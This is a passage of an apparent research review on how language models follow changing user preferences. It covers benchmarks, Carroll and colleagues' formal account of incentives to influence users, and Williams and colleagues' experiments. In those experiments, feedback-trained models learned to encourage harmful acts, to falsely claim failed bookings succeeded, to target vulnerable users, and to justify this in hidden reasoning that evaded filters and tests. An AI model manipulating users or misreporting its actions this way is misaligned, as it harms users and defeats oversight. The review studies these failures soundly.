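In the simplest case, a user announces a change of preference in the same conversation. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested this with dialogues in which a user updates preferences about meals, music and learning styles, then asks for the current value of one of them at the end. If the model answers with an old value of that preference, the researchers call this stale binding.

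In one dialogue, the user says visual learning works best for them and later says they prefer reading. Near the end, the user mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. The right answer is still "reading", but Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

To measure the effect of that late mention, Guo and colleagues built 600 pairs of dialogues that contained the same messages but placed the mention at different points. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the mention came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came two to eight messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position and answered at least 96.5% of the questions correctly.

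The error rate also depended on how the user mentioned the old choice late in the conversation. In the original dialogues, the user sounded as if they were still considering it, and Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 84.8% of the time and GPT-4o 19.0%. When the user explicitly called the old choice out of date, these rates fell to 25.5% and zero. Some of GPT-4o's original errors may have been reasonable interpretations, because someone who says they are still thinking about an option may be going back to it.

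More updates make the task harder. When 256 old values came before the current one, GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 questions, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. Few users change their minds 256 times, so recent models can probably keep track of the changes people state in an ordinary conversation.

Newer models still often failed on much harder material. In logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, where the result of one operation affected later ones, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current state on 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18. Both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. Working from the logs required following a long chain of steps, which a request to make a speech serious doesn't.

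The models that gave old values hadn't lost the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered with an old value, a simple classifier reading their internal activations still gave the current value an average probability of over 80%. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of the text. If the current value's attention score is higher than each of $k$ old values' scores by $\Delta$, the chance of picking the current value over the old ones is

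$$P(\text{current})=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta=2$, the current value wins 88% of the time against one old value but only 42% of the time against ten. Each old value is weak, but together they outweigh the current one. Measurements in Qwen2.5-7B fit this account, since the model's attention to old values was higher when it failed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so the explanation may not cover every model.

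### When the user mentions only an event

A user's preference can change between sessions without the user announcing it. HorizonBench tests this with 360 invented users, each with about six months of conversations written by language models. When a life event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but not the new preference. Later conversations only sometimes reveal the new preference.

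One user, a restaurant owner, likes stories and reflective imagery when she needs emotional support. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The tested model has to choose between five replies, including one that tells an inspiring story and one that gives her three steps for the next day.

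The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 52.8% of the 4,245 questions. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models could score below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the full history, so the obvious reply was often wrong.

The models averaged 25.1% accuracy on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty doesn't come from change. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. This small excess came almost entirely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two models that wrote questions. In a separate test with shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference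 within the last two weeks, the old preference made up 47.7% of the wrong answers.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 200 questions to separate finding the evidence from drawing the right conclusion. They gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
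| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models' main problem wasn't finding the evidence. Stating the change of preference helped a lot. An irrelevant sentence in the same place made no difference to GPT-6 Astra and gave Gemini 4 Argon less than half the gain that stating the change did.

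To check whether people could infer these changes, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for each of 60 questions, and asked them to pick the new preference from five options. The majority answer was the intended one on 87% of the questions. However, they knew which preference to think about, and could tell from the question that it might have changed.

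A model tuned to do well on this test could also learn to overreact. The preference has changed in 59% of the questions, but most events in the human survey didn't change people's preferences in the same sense. A user who mentions a promotion may want the same kind of answers as before. When an event makes a change plausible but the user hasn't confirmed it, the model could treat the old preference as uncertain and ask. Dey and colleagues found that models rarely do this unprompted.

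*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests changes across sessions, but scores whether an AI agent completes a task. The agent handles a series of food deliveries, restaurant visits and travel bookings for each of 56 invented users. It has to work out their preferences from conversations and records of what they browsed, ordered or reviewed, many of which are irrelevant. Between tasks, a user may gain, drop or modify a preference.

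Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With access to the full history, it completed an average of 50.3% of the tasks over four attempts, and 33.7% of the tasks on all four. An agent can fail one of these tasks by missing a change, overlooking a preference that never changed, or misusing a tool, so the score doesn't directly measure how well models follow changes.

The same paper suggests that knowing the current preference is only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the correct preferences, the Claude models' average rose from 46.0% to 51.2% and the DeepSeek models' from 44.1% to 52.7%. When the DeepSeek models failed, they had often chosen a popular or highly rated option that didn't suit the user.

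### Relying on the conversation text

The simplest way to adapt is to keep the whole conversation in the model's input and let the model infer which preferences are current. The input then includes the order of the user's messages and the reasons they gave, which the model needs to tell an exception from a change of preference. No separate system has to decide what to keep. This is probably enough for a recent model in a session like the retirement speech, with one or two stated changes.

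The old statements also stay in the text, where they can compete with the new ones. In HorizonBench, trying to avoid this by retrieving only the passages that resemble the user's latest question made results worse. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8% with four ways of selecting ten turns. One common search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than random selection. The conversation and the question can share few words, as when the conversation is about a restaurant fire and the user asks for confidence before a debate.

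### Keeping a record of current preferences

Another approach keeps a separate record of the user's preferences and updates it when they change. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* illustrates how detailed such a record could be.

The 2026 paper describes one simulated user with 43 preferences, each with a condition and an action. For instance, when the assistant gives a final answer, this user wants the answer before the explanation. The profile also groups preferences that conflict with each other. In the speech example, a condition would allow "serious when the husband is in the audience" to be added to the record without replacing what it contains about other speeches.

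Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a correct record helps. When they inserted a reminder of the current value just before the question, the accuracy of seven small open models rose from 5–47% to 65–99%. But the program that generated the reminders was written with prior knowledge of how users in these dialogues phrase an update. In an ordinary conversation, a model would have to recognise an update before recording it.

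In HorizonBench, notes fail when models don't recognise that a preference has changed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse when they wrote notes on the relevant conversations than when they reread the conversations themselves, even though they were told to record any changed preference. If a note leaves out the event that changed the preference, a model relying on the note lacks the evidence to correct it later. In VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.3% with the full history but 45.4% when it kept its own notes. Notes did help some weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 33.1% to 37.8%.

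Giving VitaBench agents the correct preferences produced only small gains, so an accurate record doesn't guarantee a good reply. But a user can read a record and delete mistakes. Storing the date, the reason and the user's original words with each entry would also make it easier to reverse a change that turned out to be an exception.

### Changing the weights during the session

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ROSA, that updates a small part of them after each failed reply. ROSA turns the user's reaction into a reward $r_k$ of +1 or −1. It then calculates a target policy using the formula for the best policy in preference training, with the previous turn's policy as the starting point and $r_k$ as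 the reply's score. With $\beta=1$, a rejected reply that had a probability of 30% gets a target of 14%, and every other reply becomes a little more likely. ROSA estimates the change in weights that would produce this target and applies it in one step, which is much faster than ordinary training.

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 55.8% accuracy over several attempts with ordinary feedback in the conversation and 65.8% with ROSA. On Python functions, ROSA raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.7%. A reward model that gave more detailed feedback raised ROSA's results to 67.4% on mathematics and 83.7% on Python. Because the correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same throughout the conversation, the experiments test whether ROSA helps a model correct its mistakes, not whether it helps the model follow a change of preference.

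The theory makes the same assumption. Wei and colleagues describe the user by one fixed ideal policy and state that each correction brings the model closer to it, by an amount that grows with the probability that policy gives the rejected reply. As stated, this can't be true in general. If the model already matched the user's policy exactly, it couldn't get any closer, but the theorem would still imply that it did whenever the user's policy gave the rejected reply a nonzero probability.

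Suppose a user rejects two long answers, so ROSA makes long answers less likely. If the user later wants detail, long answers stay less likely until new feedback reverses the effect. A developer can delete an outdated note, but finding and undoing one preference among changed weights is harder. Restoring the original weights at the end of each session would at least keep the outdated preference from affecting later sessions. *Words & Weights* (2026) describes a follow-up method that uses feedback to refine both the model's weights and the wording of its input, so part of the adaptation remains readable.

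Feedback about taste may also be too scarce for weight updates to work within one session. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needed about 50 interactions to adapt a model, even with a simulated user who kept commenting on style. Someone who needs a serious speech by this afternoon won't comment on its tone that often. When Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a reversed preference, the simulated user kept the old preference for 250 interactions before switching to the opposite one. That is closer to months of regular use than to a single conversation.

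## Which preferences count when the model can change them

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which request an aligned assistant should follow. The assistant may also have caused the change. If its developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging healthy eating. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

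The goal "satisfy the user" is ambiguous when the user's preferences change. This ambiguity matters more when developers train models on whole conversations, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to change what the user wants. Someone who first wanted a light retirement speech and is now pleased with a solemn one may have thought harder about the audience or just grown used to the model's drafts.

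### A decision process with changing preferences

The decision process in the earlier sections gives each finished conversation one score. Carroll and colleagues keep its states and actions but let the person's preferences change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has three new or altered parts:

- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an action.
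- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that the person would give an action if they were in cognitive state $\theta$.
- $\mathcal T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability of each next state and next cognitive state. It depends on the action, so the model can influence the person.

A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate what should happen when they are in another. For example, someone sober can want their friends to take their car keys if they get drunk, even though they will want the keys back once they are drunk. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Deciding which policy is best then requires choosing an objective, which is a rule for which cognitive state's evaluation counts at each turn.

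Treating $\theta$ as part of the ordinary state doesn't settle which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues prove that a change like this can turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary decision process if the state also records the history, but only after someone has chosen the objective.

They define influence by comparing the model with a system that always does nothing. A person's preferences may change even with that system, so a policy influences the person only if it makes some pattern of change more or less likely than the system would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This definition doesn't require the model to intend anything, and it covers side effects, where the best policy happens to change people's preferences even though the objective gives no credit for doing so.

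### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next turn. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob gives these scores:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

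Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the developer adds up the scores Bob gives at each turn. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory −100. By the second turn he is a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the next one +100 and the total is zero. The third brings the total to +100, while doing nothing for three turns would have totaled only 30.

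| Number of turns | Total for never showing them | Total for always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more turns, the best policy under this objective makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, because his original objection counts only once and his later approval counts at every turn after that.

Bob's enjoyment of the later turns justifies this objective only if a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, and nothing in the way we collect the scores guarantees that. The scores are also open to what Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting. To prevent the influence, natural Bob would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −800 in a ten-turn conversation and below −8,900 in a hundred-turn one. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and this could continue without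 end.

Adding up a person's approval at each turn can even favour influencing them when they prefer inaction in every state. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in their original state, and 25 and 20 once influenced. They prefer inaction by five points in both states. But over three turns, inaction totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced person rates both options 20 points higher.

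### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to what happens at turn $t$. The person's state is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at turn $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a system that takes no action. The optimal policy for each objective maximizes the expected value of its formula.

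| Objective | Formula | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Counts how the person feels at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Uses hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Gives no credit for winning the person over | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person unhappy for their sake |
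| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$ | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, if preferences evolve as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Rules out influence | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
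| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current turn only | Gives no credit for later effects of influence | Misses long-term harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | Uses the "correct" preferences $\theta^*$ | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | $\sum_t R_\theta(t)$ at least as high as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for every $\theta$ | Leaves the person no worse off by any of their own standards | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

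Initial reward gives a model nothing to gain from making the user easier to please, but it can lock in the preferences the user started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as he is a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot trained this way could encourage a client's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the first session.

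Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the adapted example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per turn. The best policy under initial reward still makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to stay one, because that is what he originally wanted.

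Final reward scores the whole conversation by the person's view at the end. This has the advantage that people often understand things better in hindsight, like a student who resented a demanding teacher and is later grateful. But the model can change the view that is used for scoring. If the system shows Bob a single conspiracy theory and then asks him to rate that choice, influenced Bob gives it +100, while natural Bob gives +10 if the system does nothing. Final reward therefore favours influencing Bob even in a one-turn conversation, where real-time reward does not.

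ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, starts from a condition they call unambiguous desirability:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ as judged throughout by cognitive state $\theta$. The condition allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. ParetoUD then excludes any policy that could be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

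In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome. Encouraging either career therefore satisfies ParetoUD, but doing nothing does not. In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies it, because natural Bob objects to any conspiracy theory. An advantage of the condition is that it compares scores only within each version of a person, so different versions' scores don't have to share a scale.

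The condition generalises a test for nudges that the paper attributes to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which the person should consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. An earlier test, from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, required the person's agreement only afterwards, so successful manipulation could pass it.

Pettigrew has also suggested basing decisions on a weighted average of what one's different selves want. For Bob, if natural Bob's view has weight $w$ and influenced Bob's has weight $1-w$, always showing conspiracy theories is worth $100-200w$ per turn and never showing them is worth $110w-100$. Never showing them is better when $w$ is above about 0.65, but someone has to choose $w$. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit's view is that we can't avoid this choice by evaluating a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made from some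 particular moment in that life.

The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Its supporting examples are very simple, so they can prove that each objective can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in real conversations.

### Longer and shorter horizons

The case for session training was that a short horizon leaves out what happens after a reply. But a longer horizon also has drawbacks when the model can change the user's preferences.

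Some kinds of influence take several turns, so a model trained on a shorter horizon can't learn them. A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh its early losses. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per turn, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two turns, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Number of turns | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
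|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user is the better policy only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 turns. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 turns would find no incentive to influence the user and could wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 turns was safe.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. It applies to real-time reward in a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states. The person can move from the first state to the second only through a particular action by the system, and can't move back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average score per turn after this change than any policy could earn without it, then all the best policies influence the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

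The proof mostly relies on gains adding up over the conversation. Changing the person loses a limited number of points, but the gain repeats every turn afterward. If the change loses 50 points and then earns 2 extra points per turn, the gains make up for the loss after 25 turns.

Bob doesn't quite meet the conditions, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning explains his totals. The influence described by the theorem isn't necessarily bad. A tutor who gets a pupil to enjoy mathematics also meets the condition if the pupil gives higher scores from then on. The theorem also gives no minimum length for a conversation, and many chats may be too short for the effect to matter.

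Short horizons aren't necessarily safe, though. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender system can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later scores. A system with a horizon of one turn always picks clickbait for a user who isn't disillusioned yet, while a system that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon that removes clickbait could also let a recommender learn to addict people. In a chat model, the equivalent of clickbait might be a confident answer that pleases the user now and turns out to be wrong three turns later.

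A system's horizon isn't always obvious. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and the developer repeatedly collects new data and retrains the predictor. Carroll and colleagues show that this process is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure and approaches the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. The same should apply to a chat model that developers train on one reply at a time using a score for the finished conversation. Its horizon is the whole conversation, and it has the incentives to influence the user that come with that horizon.

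### What session training implicitly optimises

Carroll and colleagues match several ways of training chat models to the objective each most resembles:

- If the user rates every reply during the conversation and training maximises the total, the objective resembles real-time reward.
- If the user rates the whole conversation at the end, it resembles final reward.
- If the developer learns the user's preferences at the start and then trains on long simulated conversations, it resembles initial reward.
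- Standard RLHF resembles myopic reward if we treat each reply as one step. If we treat each token as a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it and the text can sway them along the way.

These matches depend on strong assumptions, including that the conversation reveals the user's cognitive state and that everyone's preferences change in the same way. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the views of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. If an outside rater gives the ratings, training directly rewards influencing the rater rather than the user.

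The paper doesn't classify the specific methods from the earlier sections, so what follows is inference. MTPO and REFUEL learn from finished conversations, and if real users judged those conversations, both methods would resemble final reward. In the experiments, a reward model or an AI judge evaluated them by a standard that stayed the same throughout the conversation, which is closer to privileged reward. The chat model can't change that standard as it can change a student's preferences, but the judge may still treat a student's enthusiasm as a sign of good teaching, and then training would reward the model for making students enthusiastic.

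CollabLLM comes closest to optimizing initial reward, because its simulated user has one fixed goal. Training therefore can't teach the model to shift the user to an easier goal, but it could teach the model to treat a genuine change of mind as a mistake to correct, which would be a mild form of lock-in.

Methods that learn from users' follow-up messages optimise final reward with a horizon of one turn, although they look myopic because each message helps train one reply. Users write their follow-ups after reading the reply, so the reply has already affected the person judging it. A one-turn horizon is enough to favour influencing Bob, whereas myopic reward, which uses his view before the reply, would leave natural Bob alone. One reply rarely changes anyone as much as it changes Bob, so the practical effect may be small. Still, shortening the horizon doesn't protect users if they give feedback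 after the model has persuaded them.

None of this proves that a trained model will manipulate people, since a model may never find the best policy for its objective. The next section covers experiments on whether models learn to manipulate people in practice.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Suppose Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores them at +100 and −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, and the preferences change in the same way, so an objective that uses only this information has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the correct choice, if there is one, from the mathematics.

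A critic could reply that the two cases look alike only because their description omits that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result partly depends on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact in practice. Both points seem right. A developer can't write a formula that recognises all manipulation, but can still forbid specific methods, such as false claims and hidden aims, without deciding which of the user's preferences are correct.

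The framework combines beliefs and preferences in $\theta$, which makes it unnecessarily hard to decide which preferences count. If a user switches to a serious speech after learning that the colleague's husband will attend, a true belief has changed what they want from the speech. If the model made up the husband, deception would have caused the same change. As one possible remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

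We could also ask people how they want their preferences to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change*, a 2022 call for research on the subject, calls these wishes "preference-change preferences". It treats learning and deliberately shaping one's own character as acceptable, but not manipulation or induced addiction. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) similarly distinguishes self-development, which people start themselves, from manipulation, which another party carries out without their permission. It argues that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how it works.

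This separates the two cases if Diana asked the trainer last week to push her when she was tired and Bob made no such request. But Alice also gave her assistant a similar instruction and later withdrew it, so we still have to decide whether her earlier or later preference counts. The assistant could also influence her preferences about change.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should ideally follow changes in preference that reflect well-formed preferences, such as those people reach by deliberating over all the information, and may ignore others. A chat model would often have to guess which kind of change had occurred, and a developer would have reason to check that guess whenever the change suited the model.

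### Is doing nothing the right comparison?

A recommender system could plausibly show posts in order of date as its inactive option, but what inaction means for a chat assistant is much less clear. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In their clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

The choice can decide what ParetoUD allows. Suppose a user starts out wanting a light speech, and the model can stay silent, ask about the tone, or steer the user towards a solemn speech. These are invented scores from the user's original point of view and from the point of view they would have after the steering:

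| Model's behaviour | Original view | View after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about the tone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steers towards a solemn speech | 0.6 | 1 |

If inaction means silence, steering satisfies ParetoUD, because both versions of the user prefer a speech to no speech and asking isn't better than steering for both of them. If the baseline is a neutral question about the tone, steering fails, because the original user loses 0.3. So an objective that is too cautious with Bob can be too permissive with a useful assistant, which could steer people a good deal before they would prefer to have had no help. For a chat model, a plain and honest answer is probably a better baseline than silence, but someone has to decide what counts as plain.

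Teaching and therapy raise the opposite problem, because people use them in order to change. The constrained objective would rule out a tutor who gets a pupil interested in a subject they would otherwise have ignored, and natural shifts reward would give no credit for the new interest. Unambiguous desirability allows such influence, but only if the person would approve of it both before and after. A therapy client who endorses his unhealthy thoughts at the first session might not approve beforehand. But he has chosen to see a therapist, and that choice may be a better guide to which changes are acceptable than his opinion of each reply.

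### Setting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply directly to this work, arguing that systems can't avoid influencing preferences because people form them partly by choosing, using tools and answering questions. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A user with no view about the tone of a speech fits this description.

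They criticise ParetoUD as too conservative and say, incorrectly, that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always meets the first condition, but ParetoUD still rejects it when another policy is better for every version of the person, as in Taylor's case. Their broader complaint is that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, which Carroll and colleagues also say.

Their alternative is to maximise the person's estimated well-being within limits on how the system may change them. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict between these layers at turn $t$, the total must stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$:

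$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight. A model that helps an angry user write a cruel message to a friend, for example, serves a momentary want but increases conflict with the user's longer-term commitments. A second limit requires that the user doesn't regret what happened when judging it by their final preferences. A third restricts how far the model may move the user's preferences compared with a baseline policy.

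The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, since influenced Bob has no regrets. He may not have much inner conflict either, if his goals and values have all changed together. Most of his protection would then come from the limit on influence, which again requires a baseline. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and don't specify the tolerances. One practical advantage over ParetoUD is that a developer can allow a little influence without allowing unlimited influence.

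All these proposals assume that the developer is trying to serve the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions and then appears to give them what they want. Measuring satisfaction would not reveal this, and neither would inspecting conversations one at a time if each contained only a slight push. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations. It cites earlier work in which a system's recommendations fed back into its training data, and users became more alike and were served less well.

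## Approval-seeking and behaviour drift in long conversations

An objective can reward a model for influencing its user, but the model may never learn how. Researchers have therefore looked for two faults that can emerge in conversation. Approval-seeking means writing replies that win the user's approval when a different reply would serve the user better. Sycophancy is the most familiar kind, and hiding a mistake to avoid a complaint is another. Behaviour drift is a change in how the model behaves as the conversation grows longer. The model might give in to the user more often, stray from its assigned role, or stop responding to what the user has told it.

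Approval-seeking and behaviour drift can both look like ordinary adaptation. Suppose the user has three minutes for a retirement speech, and the model warns that a 900-word draft will take about six. The user writes, "I'm sure it's fine," and the model agrees. The model has given in, because the user gave no reason to change its estimate. If the user had written that the organiser was now allowing ten minutes, agreeing would have been right. Matters of taste are different. If the user insists on keeping a joke that the model advised against, the model should keep it but shouldn't start calling it hilarious.

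*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in whole conversations, turns this distinction into two rules. A model should hold a well-supported position when the user only insists, gets upset or appeals to status, and should revise it when the user provides new facts or reasoning.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when users' approval is the reward. The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model simulated their ratings of its replies. KTO, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad, then made the approved replies more probable. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

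The researchers built four environments, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences |
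| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed them too.

In the first version of therapy talk, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made most users reward good advice instead. A short description of each user suggested either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from the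 other users.

A small minority is enough because the model can gain approval from the 2% of users who are vulnerable without losing any from the other 98%. If the approval rate among vulnerable users rises from 20% to 90%, the overall rate rises by only 1.4 points, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary progress. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

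The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

The second mitigation was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version tested worked in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline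 ones it missed still taught the model harmful behaviour.

The researchers also let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. There, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore not expose approval-seeking, because training on approval can distort the reasoning too.

This is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in users' feedback, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and no real person took part. They call the action-advice set-up unrealistic because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience. But real users do sometimes reward bad replies. In the chat logs, people thanked a model for going along with an inappropriate request.

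The experiment also provides little evidence about long conversations, since the model wrote only one or two replies in each. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models didn't become noticeably more harmful. They expect better training methods to change this. The experiment does show that approval-seeking doesn't require a long conversation.

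### The GPT-4o update

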